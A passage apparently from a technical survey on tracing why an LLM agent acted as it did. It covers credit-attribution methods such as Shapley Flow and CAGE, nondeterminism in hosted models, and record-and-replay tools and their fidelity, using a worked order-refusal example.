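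The rule can also give no credit to inputs that matter. If the baseline order were 4 units at 30 euros, its total would also be 144 euros, and the rule would give both inputs zero. But the smaller quantity alone would have lowered the total to 108 euros and the order would have passed, while the higher price raised the total back to 144 euros. The exact shares are +0.5 for the price and −0.5 for the quantity. The 2019 paper also examines RevealCancel, a rule that takes more computation and separates the inputs that push a value up from those that push it down. Adapted to this case, it recovers the exact shares. It would not help with the original order, in which both inputs push the total up.

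The shares also depend on how an engineer divides up the code. If one tool does both the arithmetic and the comparison, an auditor can calculate its Shapley values directly and get 0.5 each. If the comparison moves to a separate tool and the auditor uses the rescale rule, the shares become 0.42 and 0.58, although every order still gets the same verdict. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They suggest that methods with exact guarantees, or models that people can interpret directly, may be better for high-stakes decisions.

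### Putting credit on the links

In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) give credit to the links of a causal graph instead of its nodes. They formally require a link's credit to stay the same wherever the investigator draws the boundary around the part to be explained. Without this property, called boundary consistency, adding detail about a tool's inner workings could change the credit of everything before it.

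Shapley Flow changes one input at a time and carries the change through to the final output. Every link on the route gets credit for the resulting change in the output, and the method averages this credit over the possible orderings. For the order at the 130-euro limit, this gives 0.5 to the link from the price to the total, 0.5 to the link from the quantity to the total, and 1 to the link from the total to the verdict. The credit entering each intermediate node equals the credit leaving it. The method also works for pipelines that have no derivatives.

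But this procedure has to run every step after a changed input on combinations of values that never occurred, such as 3 units at 30 euros, so an investigator can't use it to combine scores already computed for the parts. It also needs the complete causal graph in advance.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that in Shapley Flow, credit can originate only at the graph's starting nodes. An intermediate step may also contribute something of its own. For example, a vague request may leave the model to choose between 2 and 3 units. Wang and colleagues had partly allowed for this in their experiments by attaching a separate source of random variation to each node. Sun and colleagues compare seven variants of the Shapley value on a small graph, criticize them, and propose another, DAG-SHAP, as the only one with four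 properties they consider essential. Researchers who start from different requirements therefore still get different splits of credit from the same graph.

### Adding up influence along paths through text

The order agent's documents and messages are text, so there is no difference $m - m'$ to divide by. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, present a method for text called CAGE. Earlier methods typically measured how the prompt directly influenced each generated sentence and ignored influence that passed through other generated sentences. CAGE includes both kinds:

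1. An existing attribution method scores the influence of every earlier sentence, in the prompt or the output, on each generated sentence.
2. CAGE replaces negative scores with zero.
3. It scales the scores for each generated sentence so that they add up to 1.
4. It multiplies the scores along each path from a prompt sentence to the output, and adds up the products for all the paths.

If $A_{ij}$ is the scaled influence of sentence $j$ on sentence $i$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, the total influence is

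$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

The term $A^2$ covers paths with one sentence in between, $A^3$ covers paths with two, and so on. The series ends because no sentence can influence an earlier one.

CAGE covers only text that the model generates, so the investigator has to supply the scores for a tool's result. Suppose the scaled scores for the order are as follows, with the verdict's score added by hand:

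| Step | Influences on it |
|---|---|
| Check request | User's request 0.4, price list 0.5, shipping note 0.1 |
| Verdict | Check request 1.0 |
| Refusal | Verdict 0.8, user's request 0.2 |

The price list's total influence on the refusal is 0.8 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.40. The user's request gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the shipping note gets 0.08. Again the shares add up to 1. But suppose the note influenced the check request only through a delivery time that the model copied into a comment field. The check's code never reads that field, so the note did not influence the verdict by this route, and its share should be 0 instead of 0.08. Separate nodes for the price, the quantity and the comment would remove this error, but the investigator would then have to divide the influence on the verdict between price and quantity, which the rescale rule did incorrectly.

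Scaling the scores to 1 can also inflate measurement noise. The thermometer tool in the first section returned 25 degrees whatever the model sent, but if noise led an attribution method to give the call a tiny score, scaling would turn that score into a full share. Removing negative scores discards evidence against an outcome. If the agent's instructions mentioned the limit but not the tax, a price list that pointed toward approval would get zero instead of a negative score. Walker and Ewetz keep both rules because, without them, the signs flipped along the paths and some values became extremely large.

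They tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four models of up to 8 billion weights. On mathematics questions with irrelevant sentences mixed in, they measured the proportion of relevant sentences that got between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE scored higher than direct attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 per cent on average. The largest gain was from 0.196 to 0.458, which still left more than half of the relevant sentences outside that range. CAGE also did better in all 120 comparisons in which the researchers deleted sentences from the prompt in order of their scores. These tests support the ranking of sentences more than the scores themselves, since the price list's score of 0.40 could be quite wrong and the price list could still be ranked correctly.

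Methods that work inside a single model use similar conventions. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) traces credit backward through attention layers, where influence can take three routes, and gives each route one third of the credit.

### Scores in different units

The rules above assume that every stage produces the same kind of score. An investigator who combines methods from the earlier sections would have something more like this:

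| Method | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Taint tracking | Yes | Whether a route from the price to the verdict exists |
| Likelihood score | 6.8 | How much the search result raised the log-probability of the check request |
| Shapley value | 30 euros | The price's share of the rise in the total |
| Repeated draws | −20 points | The change in the refusal rate when the model rewrites a check request based on a vague order |
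| Written feedback | "The total is 36 euros too high" | An opinion about an error |

Multiplying a log-probability by a number of euros gives a figure with no clear meaning. Converting the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 makes the multiplication possible but discards their original sizes, which made them informative.

Yes-or-no links are especially common in graphs of agent runs. *DeFA* (2026) has a language model infer the rules by which an agent framework exchanges messages. An ordinary program then applies those rules to link, for example, a tool request to its result, and the system also adds links based on meaning. *ASCon* (2026) has a language model draw an arrow if a later step uses an earlier step's content, responds to it, or works toward a goal set by the earlier step. If each arrow counted as 1, the user's request would appear to influence the check as strongly as the price does,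 because the request sets the goal for almost every step.

Even scores that look alike may rank components differently and use different scales. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* compared two likelihood scores, the gain from revealing a component and the loss from removing it, on 1,349 runs. For safety refusals, the component with the largest gain was the labelled cause 15 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the component with the largest loss. For actions that carried out the user's task, the figures were 62 per cent for the gain and 37 per cent for the loss. The gain is a total over the action's tokens and the loss is an average per token, so for a ten-token action they would differ by a factor of ten even if they reflected the same influence.

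Researchers want to chain scores because short links are easier to score than long ones. The benchmark supports this, although the labels came from a language model, with some human review. For safety refusals, the removal score found the labelled cause 95 per cent of the time when that cause came immediately before the refusal, but 45 per cent when other steps came between.

### Links that hold separately but not together

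An input can affect an intermediate result, and that result can affect the final output, without the tested change to the input affecting the output. Lowering the unit price from 40 to 38 euros lowers the total from 144 to 136.80, and lowering the total from 144 to 126 changes the verdict. But the price change doesn't change the verdict, because 136.80 is still over the limit. The test of the total's effect on the verdict used a larger drop in the total than the price change produced.

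Philosophers discuss this as the question of whether causation is transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, A must cause C. In *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, Halpern accepts that transitivity sometimes fails and looks for natural conditions under which it holds. In the order example, the links combine if the investigator uses the same change throughout. A price of 35 euros gives a total of 126, which gives "within limit". A retriever's cut-off can break a chain in the same way.

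Scores for joint causes don't add up to the total effect. At the 130-euro limit, returning either the price or the quantity to its baseline reverses the refusal, so each has an effect of 1, although the total change is only 1. Shah's planted pair of faulty steps was double-counted in the same way. At a limit of 90 euros, either increase is enough to cause the refusal, so undoing just one changes nothing and both effects are zero. *EDGE* (2026) points out that most methods for explaining failed agent runs look for a single decisive error. It instead uses patterns across many runs to model how some categories of error make others more likely. This captures combinations of errors but doesn't show which combination caused a particular failure.

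Repeated calls to a search tool form a cycle if the graph has only one node for the tool, because each search influences the model and the model influences the next search. Shapley Flow and CAGE both need a graph without cycles, so the investigator has to give each call its own node. An exact Shapley calculation for forty searches would then have to evaluate about a trillion combinations of searches.

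Giving each call its own node can also change the scores. Suppose the agent searches twice, finds the same price list both times, and refuses only if it has the check's result and at least one copy of the list. If the two searches and the check are separate players, the check gets 2/3 and each search gets 1/6, so the searches together get 1/3. If the two searches count as one player, they get 1/2. Both calculations are correct, and the shares add up to 1 in each. An investigator can divide credit between the tools first and then between each tool's calls, but someone has to choose the grouping beforehand.

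### What an investigator can join safely

Judgments that one step is independent of another, or may depend on it, can be combined across a whole run. If the graph is complete and contains no route from the shipping note to the refusal, the note had no influence, however many tools and model calls the run contains. Following every possible link never misses a real influence. But it doesn't show how large each influence is, and once a document enters the model's context, almost everything afterward may depend on it.

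An investigator can combine the tools' formulas by substitution if their code is visible. Suppose another tool first converts a dollar price $d$ at 0.90 euros to the dollar. The refusal condition for 3 units then becomes 3 × 0.90 × 1.2 × $d$ > 130, so the tools refuse any price above 40.12 dollars. Unlike the rescale rule, substitution keeps the exact threshold. The investigator can also calculate exact Shapley values from the formula by testing the four combinations of price and quantity. But substitution doesn't work past a model call or a service with hidden code, and a long program may have too many routes to cover.

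Rerunning the agent avoids the need to combine scores. If the investigator changes the price list to 35 euros and reruns the agent to the end, the change in the refusal rate already includes the effect of every threshold and joint cause along the way. But the rerun doesn't show how the influence travelled, and the effects of several such changes, measured separately, still need not add up to their combined effect. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) has a similar limit. It describes a sequence of eight agents that helps people write prompts, and it presents separate evidence for three of them but makes claims about results only for the whole sequence.

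An investigator can recover some of the detail by chaining probabilities instead of scores. Let $x$ be the price that the model writes in the check request. Then

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{list}) = \sum_x P(x \mid \text{list})\,P(\text{refusal} \mid x).$$

If the model copies the new price of 35 euros in 95 per cent of reruns and writes 40 in the rest, and the final message always follows the verdict, the agent refuses in 5 per cent of reruns. The formula holds only if the price list affects the refusal through $x$ alone. In the order agent, the model still has the list in its input when it writes the final message, so it could do its own arithmetic and override the verdict. The investigator would therefore also have to measure the list's direct effect on the message.

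## Whether a past run can be restored

Rerunning the agent from a changed step avoids the need to combine scores, but the investigator must first restore the agent to its state just before that step. Suppose an auditor changes the price in the price list to 35 euros and restarts the agent without restoring that state. The retriever may return a different shipping note, or the model may write a different quantity, so an approval would be weak evidence about the effect of the price. ReplayRCA avoided this problem by using a simulated retailer, but most agents use live services, and many use a model on another company's servers.

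### Why a second run differs even at temperature zero

A setting called the temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. As *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sets out, a token $i$ with logit $z_i$ has the probability

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

at temperature $T$. Suppose the model with the vague order writes quantity 3 in 80 per cent of runs at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the share would be 94 per cent. At 0 the software always picks the token with the highest logit, which removes the random draw.

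The outputs of hosted models, which run on a provider's servers, still vary at temperature 0. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at this setting as "mostly deterministic". *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature 0, and the smaller llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time.

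Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of this variation to rounding and to the way servers group requests. Computers store decimals with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When the lab added the same eight numbers in random orders, it got 102 different totals.

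The same request can give different results because a server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up the sums. The request can therefore go through its additions in one order when the server is quiet and in another when it is busy. The server would repeat its results exactly if it received the same set of requests, but no single user can arrange that. A popular explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this doesn't apply to the calculations a language model normally uses, since 1,000 repetitions of the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor gave identical results.

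These rounding differences are tiny, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they change the chosen token only when the two highest scores are nearly equal. Rounding would almost never change the check request in the original order, but a vaguer request might leave 2 and 3 almost tied. One changed token can alter everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that in reasoning models, small differences in early tokens can lead to quite different chains of reasoning, and that the number and version of the processors also affect the output. Differences are more likely in long runs. If each of 40 model calls had an independent 1 per cent chance of differing, about a third of reruns would differ somewhere.

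Providers offer partial help. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may get slightly different outputs over time, and provides a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" to help customers track changes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three requests to a hosted model, byte for byte and with the same seed, at a temperature of 1. None of the four replies they could compare matched the original, while all 34 calls on a server they controlled matched exactly. The hosted sample is very small, and no reply included a fingerprint, so the provider may have ignored the seed. Some models no longer accept a temperature setting. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists Claude Opus 4.7 among them.

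Software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size can remove the variation that batch size causes in a model's outputs, and *Stochastic CHAOS* reports identical outputs from systems that use it. This helps an investigator who has the model's weights, but anyone who depends on a hosted model needs a copy of its original replies.

### What a recorder has to capture

Record and replay is an old debugging technique. A recorder saves every result that might differ next time, and the program later runs again with the saved results in place of fresh ones. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, applied it to systems in which several language-model agents work together. Their tool, SymTrace, intercepts each model call and tool call without changing the agents' code. It saves a replay bundle

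$$S = \langle T, s_0, c, G, O, R \rangle,$$

where $T$ is the task, $s_0$ the starting state, $c$ the settings, $G$ a graph of which events depend on which, $O$ the order in which the events happened and $R$ the recorded requests and results. For the order agent, $O$ and $R$ would look like this:

| Event | Request | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model call with the user's order | A search request |
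| 2 | Search of the company's documents | The price list and the shipping note |
| 3 | Model call with both documents added | A check with quantity 3 and price 40 |
| 4 | Check of 3 units at 40 euros | "over limit" |
| 5 | Model call with the verdict added | A message refusing the order |

The order of events needs to be recorded separately because the graph may allow more than one. If an agent queries two databases at once, either answer could reach the prompt first, and the model's response might depend on which does.

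SymTrace restores a past run by restarting the real harness and feeding it the recorded results, not by loading a saved copy of its memory. The harness has to behave identically the second time to reach the same state. If it writes today's date into the prompt or gives each order a random number, the replayed request won't match the original unless the recorder also saved the clock reading or random number.

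Luan and colleagues state four conditions for a faithful replay:

1. The task, starting state, code and settings stay the same.
2. The harness always takes the same next step from the same state, input and result.
3. The recorder captures every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state.
4. The replay returns a recorded result only after checking the request's position and content. It also compares each rebuilt step with the original by means of a hash, a short code computed from the data that almost certainly changes if the data change.

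The model and the tools don't have to be deterministic, because the replay uses their recorded results. The third condition is the hardest to guarantee. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a recorder in which developers mark each call to be saved, so any call they forget runs live during the replay. The recorder needs little time or storage, taking a median of 23 microseconds per call and storing at most 1.44 kilobytes.

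### A call that nobody recorded

During a replay, the software must match each request to a recorded result. SymTrace checks the request's position in the run and its content, and stops at the first mismatch. Chronicle counts the calls to each tool or model and returns the recorded results for that tool or model in order. It stops if the number of calls changes, but not if calls to different tools happen in a different order.

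Matching becomes difficult once the investigator has changed something. With the price list edited to 35 euros, the model requests a check of 3 units at 35 euros, and the record contains a verdict only for 40. There are several ways to handle this:

| Rule | What the agent receives | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Return the next recorded result for this tool | "over limit" | A false refusal, which makes the price seem irrelevant |
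| Stop the replay | Nothing | No answer, but no false one either |
| Call the real tool | "within limit" | Correct if the tool is unchanged and safe to call |
| Ask a simulation of the tool | Depends on the simulation | As reliable as the simulation |

The first row shows why counting calls isn't enough for this experiment. A mismatch before the changed step means that the replay has gone wrong, while new requests after it are what the investigator wants to observe. SymTrace requires exact matches up to the changed step and sends every later request to the live model and tools. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, similarly distinguishes a live rerun, in which the tools run again, from a controlled replay with frozen data. Khatchadourian argues that a controlled replay also needs an explicit rule for unmatched calls, because the agent may make calls that the frozen data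 doesn't cover.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes such a rule in detail. In one of the recorder's replay modes, the replay ends with an error if a call has no match in the recording or if the program never uses a recorded reply. Users can choose to continue after a mismatch, but the software still logs it. A tool call without a recorded result runs live only if the user has allowed that kind of call. The kinds range from calls that only read data to calls that affect the outside world. The software classifies every tool connected through the Model Context Protocol as unknown, even if the tool comes with hints about its behavior. It reports network connections made during a replay but doesn't block them, so it can't guarantee that replaying an old run has no new effects.

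### How well SymTrace reproduced failures

Luan and colleagues ran three multi-agent systems once on each of 200 web tasks, such as finding facts or changing records on a site. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed and had complete records. Three people independently marked where each failure began, and a fourth reviewed the evidence and made the final choice. The first three all picked the same step in 74 per cent of cases, so the starting point was often open to dispute.

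The researchers then tried three times to reproduce each failure, either by rerunning the whole task or by replaying the run up to the marked step and continuing live. Every request used temperature 0. Full reruns reproduced the failure 67.97 per cent of the time, and SymTrace raised this to 80.78 per cent. The chance that all three attempts reproduced the failure rose from 41.42 to 52.43 per cent.

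SymTrace rebuilt the earlier steps exactly in every case, so the remaining failures to reproduce came from elsewhere. The marked step and everything after it ran live. In one run, Wikipedia's interface had originally returned a page, but during the replay it rejected the request for coming too soon after others. A language model also judged whether two failures were the same, and it sometimes missed a match. In addition, 71 per cent of cases had only two or three steps to restore, and the benefit was greater for longer histories:

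| Steps restored from the record | Gain in reproduction over a full rerun (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 9.8 |
| 4 to 8 | 17.8 |
| 9 or more | 25.7 |

This pattern is encouraging for long agent runs, where a full rerun has more chances to drift. But the 80.78 per cent also depends on how the live part of the run went, so it is not the rate at which SymTrace restores a state correctly.

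### Repairs from a restored run

The same 536 failures show how much a targeted change achieves once the earlier steps stay fixed. Luan and colleagues compared methods that rerun the entire task with methods that change one step of a replayed run:

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Change the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Change a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Rerun with a critic's advice | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
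| Rerun after reflecting on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Rerun without guidance | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Change a step with suspicious behaviour | 1 | 20.15% |

For the last method, rules and a language model check each completed step for signs of trouble, such as ignoring an instruction or repeating a failed action. If a step looks suspicious, SymTrace restores the run to that point and gives the agent an instruction that addresses the problem. Doing this once repaired almost three times as many failures as up to three unguided reruns. The random-step method also used the replay but repaired few failures, so the replay alone doesn't explain the improvement. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of the instruction.

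Even the 6.90 per cent repair rate of the reruns without guidance may be due to luck. When the researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 repetitions failed. In one failed run, the agent had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. None of the runs obtained the weather records, but in an unguided rerun the agent gave the accepted answer, 30 per cent, while admitting that it relied on general historical patterns. The scoring program counted this as a repair.

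### Running new code against an old run

An investigator may instead want to change a tool's code while keeping the model's earlier decisions unchanged. In what Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay, the developer chooses which calls run live with the new code, and Chronicle reuses the recorded results of all the others.

Suppose the company is considering a limit of 150 euros and wants to know how it would have affected the recorded order. Events 1 to 3 come from the record, so the model again requests a check of 3 units at 40 euros. The new check runs live, computes 144 euros and returns "within limit". The model must also generate the final message live, because the recorded message is a refusal.

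Chawla and Koul tested the idea on six incidents:

- a refund that used the order number as the amount
- a payment in the wrong currency
- a trade that read a sum of money as a number of shares
- an email to too many people
- a payout to a substituted account
- the deletion of a live company file

In the trading incident, the customer wanted to trade about $1,000 worth of shares, but the tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Each incident had a faulty tool and a corrected version with a guard, such as a cap on the size of the trade. The test took the model's first reply from the record and ran the tool on it. In all six cases, the test failed with the faulty tool and passed with the corrected one. It also passed after harmless edits. A comparison test that took every result from the record failed in every case, because it never ran the new code.

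To check the tests further, the researchers made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The cut-point tests caught 51. Another 110 made no difference on the recorded input, so no test that used these recordings could have caught them. The remaining 31 affected only details that the tests deliberately ignored, and the guard still stopped the unsafe action. Similarly, a single recorded order can show what a new check does with 3 units at 40 euros, but not whether it handles other orders correctly.

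These results are evidence that the mechanism works, but they don't show that it works on messy real failures. The agents had only three steps, simulated models replaced the real ones, and Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, guards and tests together. Chronicle also assumes that a call's output depends only on its recorded input, which is false for a tool that reads a clock or a database.

### Replay certificates

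A replay can match every recorded request and still leave the agent in a slightly different state. In an audit from November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a claim about why an agent acted needs a test run from a restored state, and that investigators also need to measure how closely the state was restored. The same agent should continue from the same state, with only the proposed cause changed in its history. An investigator might correct an error in the history, attribute the same text to a different source, replace text with neutral text of equal length, or insert a known error.

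Their replay certificate is the measured rate at which a restored run agrees with a reference run. They found no certificate reported for any of the rerun methods they reviewed. SymTrace reconstructs earlier steps exactly but doesn't test whether the restored system would have continued as the original did, so it doesn't quite provide a certificate either.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp divide an agent's state into the environment, such as files and databases, and the running process, which includes open files and random number streams. To see whether the second part matters, they took snapshots of a test environment in 24 different states. The environment's tools failed at random, in 5 per cent of calls in one version and 20 per cent in another. A fixed program chose every action, so any difference had to come from the environment and not from a language model. The restored snapshots were identical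 to the originals by their hashes, but many continued differently:

| Comparison | States that diverged, 5% tool failures | States that diverged, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by executing the recorded steps again, against the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored snapshot against the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
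| Five restored snapshots against one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot with the random stream's position saved, against the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

A computer's random numbers usually come from a fixed sequence that the seed determines. Suppose the sequence begins 0.62, 0.03, 0.47, 0.91, and a tool call fails if its number is below 0.05. The live run makes two calls before the snapshot, and its next two calls get 0.47 and 0.91 and succeed. A restored process with the same seed starts the sequence again, so its second call after the restore gets 0.03 and fails. Five restored copies would agree with one another because they all restart the sequence in the same way. A test that only compares the copies would miss the error, so the investigator needs a reference run that didn't come from the snapshot.

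Running the recorded steps again worked because the tools used the same random numbers as before. A replay that returned recorded results without running the tools would not use those numbers. If a tool that uses random numbers ran in the same process as the harness, such a replay could leave the random stream in the wrong position for the first live call, even with a perfect transcript.

The program retried failed calls, so final scores were unaffected in every condition, and comparing outcomes alone would have missed the problem. The experiment shows that a matching hash covers only what someone put in the snapshot. It doesn't show whether a language model would have behaved differently, for example by giving up after a failed call. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar problem in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps for testing agents. Copying the saved database files back had no effect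 at first, because the software kept using the databases already in memory, and no error message appeared.

### Exact and distributional agreement

Exact agreement means that the restored run repeats the reference run bit for bit when both receive the same random inputs. Distributional agreement means that many restored runs produce each outcome about as often as many runs from the original state. An auditor needs exact agreement for a claim about what one particular run would have done, but distributional agreement is enough for a claim about how often the agent would refuse.

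Exact agreement may be impossible for hosted models. *NovaFabric* (2026), an earlier paper on the recorder, guarantees identical output only if the original run was deterministic, even with the original weights, software and data. Distributional agreement is possible with hosted models, but establishing it takes many runs. If the original and restored agents each refuse the vague order in 100 of 125 runs, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in their refusal rates still extends about 10 percentage points on either side of zero.

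An auditor also can't run the original state 125 times after the fact, because the company's agent passed through it only once. The certificate therefore has to come from earlier test runs of the same system, in which engineers compare live continuations with restored ones. It gives a general rate for the system, so the run under review could still be an exception.

### What has to match

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, showed how much the success rate of a replay depends on the standard it has to meet. They took all 71 failed runs from an old AppWorld archive and executed the recorded code again, without any new model calls. One version of the replay used the settings in the archive, including a random seed. The other also reset the seed before every recorded step. The table shows how many runs passed in both of two attempts:

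| What had to match the original | Archive settings | Seed reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test result | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test result | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test result only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

One run took too long to finish in either version. The two versions differ by 26 runs under the strictest standard and by none under the weakest. In 25 of the 29 runs that the archive settings failed to reproduce, the first mismatch was in the text of a login token, a code that keeps a program logged in and has a randomly chosen expiry time. All but one of those runs had the right final database and test result, and the other was too slow to check. Ignoring mismatches in this text would be risky in a live replay, though, because a model reads it and might react.

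The remaining four runs had different data in the phone app's database, including password reset codes, although their printed output and test results matched. Liu and Lu compared the rows themselves to make sure that the difference wasn't only in how the software had logged the changes.

Even the strictest standard missed a difference in one run, where both versions had the same output, database rows and test result. Liu and Lu then made the same call in each version, to send a password reset code to a fixed address. Both calls returned the same response but wrote different rows to the database, because the versions' random streams were at different positions and generated different codes. The difference disappeared when Liu and Lu gave both versions the same seed just before the call. Both codes would have worked, so this difference might never affect a user.

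A second difference in the same run could matter more. The agent had logged in 20 times but printed only its first token. With the seed reset, every login produced the same token, as in the historical log, while the archive settings produced 20 different ones. The researchers added a short program that logged out with the latest token and then tried to use the first one. With the seed reset, the later requests failed because the logout had cancelled the shared token, but with the archive settings the first token still worked and the program changed a playlist. An agent continuing from these two apparently identical states could therefore reach different results.

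Scoring a run can interfere with saving its database changes. AppWorld's scoring program changes which database some of its software refers to, so saving the changes after scoring would have reduced the number of successful replays from 68 to 58. Liu and Lu corrected all ten affected cases by saving from the original databases. Their audit covers only one old version of AppWorld, and the token example is a single run, so the audit can't be used to estimate how often such differences occur elsewhere.

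When Khatchadourian compared repeated live runs of financial agents, how closely they matched also depended on the standard used. In a task about errors in company data, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three trials on 84 per cent of cases, but used the same sequence of tools on only 26 per cent. In one case, all three trials recorded a decision to quarantine a faulty record, but only one also called a tool to alert a person, a difference that an auditor comparing decisions alone would have missed. The 84 per cent may be too high, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't read the agent's decision.

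How often all the runs agree also depends on the number of trials. If an agent independently gives one answer 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, three trials all agree 73 per cent of the time, but eight all agree only 43 per cent of the time. A replay report therefore needs to state how many runs it compared and what had to match.

### What cannot be reset

Replaying a recorded result gives the agent the same information it read before, but doesn't repeat the effects of its action. Luan and colleagues point out that replaying a stored success message doesn't recreate the object that the original call wrote. If the order check places a hold on the order, replaying its result in a fresh copy of the system returns "over limit" without creating the hold. If the agent later looks up the order's live status, it will find no hold and may try to resubmit the order.

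They describe three situations in which the problem doesn't arise. The earlier steps may have made no lasting changes that matter later, the investigator may be able to reset the environment and safely repeat the writes, or the service may offer a saved state from the right moment. Their experiment didn't exclude runs outside these situations, and 70 of its 200 tasks involved changes to a site. SymTrace may therefore have been unable to reproduce some failures because the researchers hadn't restored the environment.

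When rerunning an edited run, an investigator can give the agent the saved text of a web page that it opened in the original run. If the edit leads the agent to a page that it never opened before, only today's version is available, and it may contain information that didn't exist during the original run.

Some effects can't be undone. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) describes compensation steps, a technique from systems that span several services, in which a later action offsets an earlier one. For example, the company could release a hold or refund a charge. Mandl and colleagues argue that where no such step exists, the control may need to come before the action. Chawla and Koul likewise recommend running live replays of destructive tools in a sandbox, an isolated test copy.

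A compensation step also doesn't restore the past. If the agent emails its refusal to a supplier, a second email can correct the first, but the supplier may already have sold the goods to someone else. An investigator can replay the run up to that email, let the model write it again from the edited price list, and stop the software from sending it. Anything the agent does after that depends on a reply the supplier never wrote, so the investigator would have to invent one.

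## What would have happened when a tool's answer is partly chance

Suppose an investigator can restore a run perfectly, change one request to an outside service and let the agent continue. If the service's answers vary by chance, repeating this experiment shows how often the change alters the outcome, but not whether it would have done so in the run under review, which is what an auditor needs to know.

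### Two requests and one failure

Suppose the agent can reserve stock by sending a service either request A or request B, and each succeeds half of the time. The agent sent A and the reservation failed. Whether B would have succeeded depends on how chance affects the service's response. In the table, a coin stands for any outside source of randomness with two equally likely results.

| Design | What determines success | Would B have succeeded? |
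|---|---|---|
| Shared coin | Heads means success for either request | No |
| Reversed coin | Heads means success for A, tails means success for B | Yes |
| Separate coins | Each request has its own coin | With probability one half |

All three designs produce the same test results. An investigator who sends each request 10,000 times will get about 5,000 successes per request under any of them. Each call uses a new toss, so the investigator sees only how that toss affects one request. To tell the designs apart, the investigator would have to know what the same toss would have done to both requests.

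Many other designs are possible. Let $s$ be the probability that a toss would make both requests succeed. A succeeds half of the time, so the probability that only A would succeed is ½ − $s$, and the same is true of B. Given that A failed, the probability that B would have succeeded is therefore

$$\frac{\tfrac12 - s}{\tfrac12} = 1 - 2s.$$

Since $s$ can be anything from 0 to ½, the answer can be anything from 0 to 1, and more reruns do not narrow that range.

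Reruns are more informative when the success rates differ. Let $a$ be the success rate of A and $b$ that of B. Given that A failed, the probability $P$ that B would have succeeded satisfies

$$\frac{\max(0,\ b-a)}{1-a} \;\le\; P \;\le\; \frac{\min(b,\ 1-a)}{1-a}.$$

*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) credits bounds of this form to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lower limit holds because, if B succeeds more often than A, the extra successes must occur when A would have failed. The formula assumes that whatever led the agent to choose A did not also affect the chance factors in the service's response.

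| A succeeds | B succeeds | Chance that B would have succeeded, given that A failed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| 50% | 60% | 20 to 100% |
| 50% | 90% | 80 to 100% |
| 20% | 90% | 87.5 to 100% |
| 90% | 5% | 0 to 50% |

In the third and fourth rows, an auditor who only has to decide whether B would more likely than not have worked can answer yes without knowing how the service is designed.

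### A hidden number and an arbitrary order

The same problem arises with more than two outcomes. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, asked whether patients who died would have survived under a different treatment policy. They showed that several structural causal models can match every measurable probability and still give different answers for a single case. The answer for a single case is therefore non-identifiable, meaning that no amount of data of the available kind can determine it.

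In their example, an action leads to one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability under the recorded action | Probability under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

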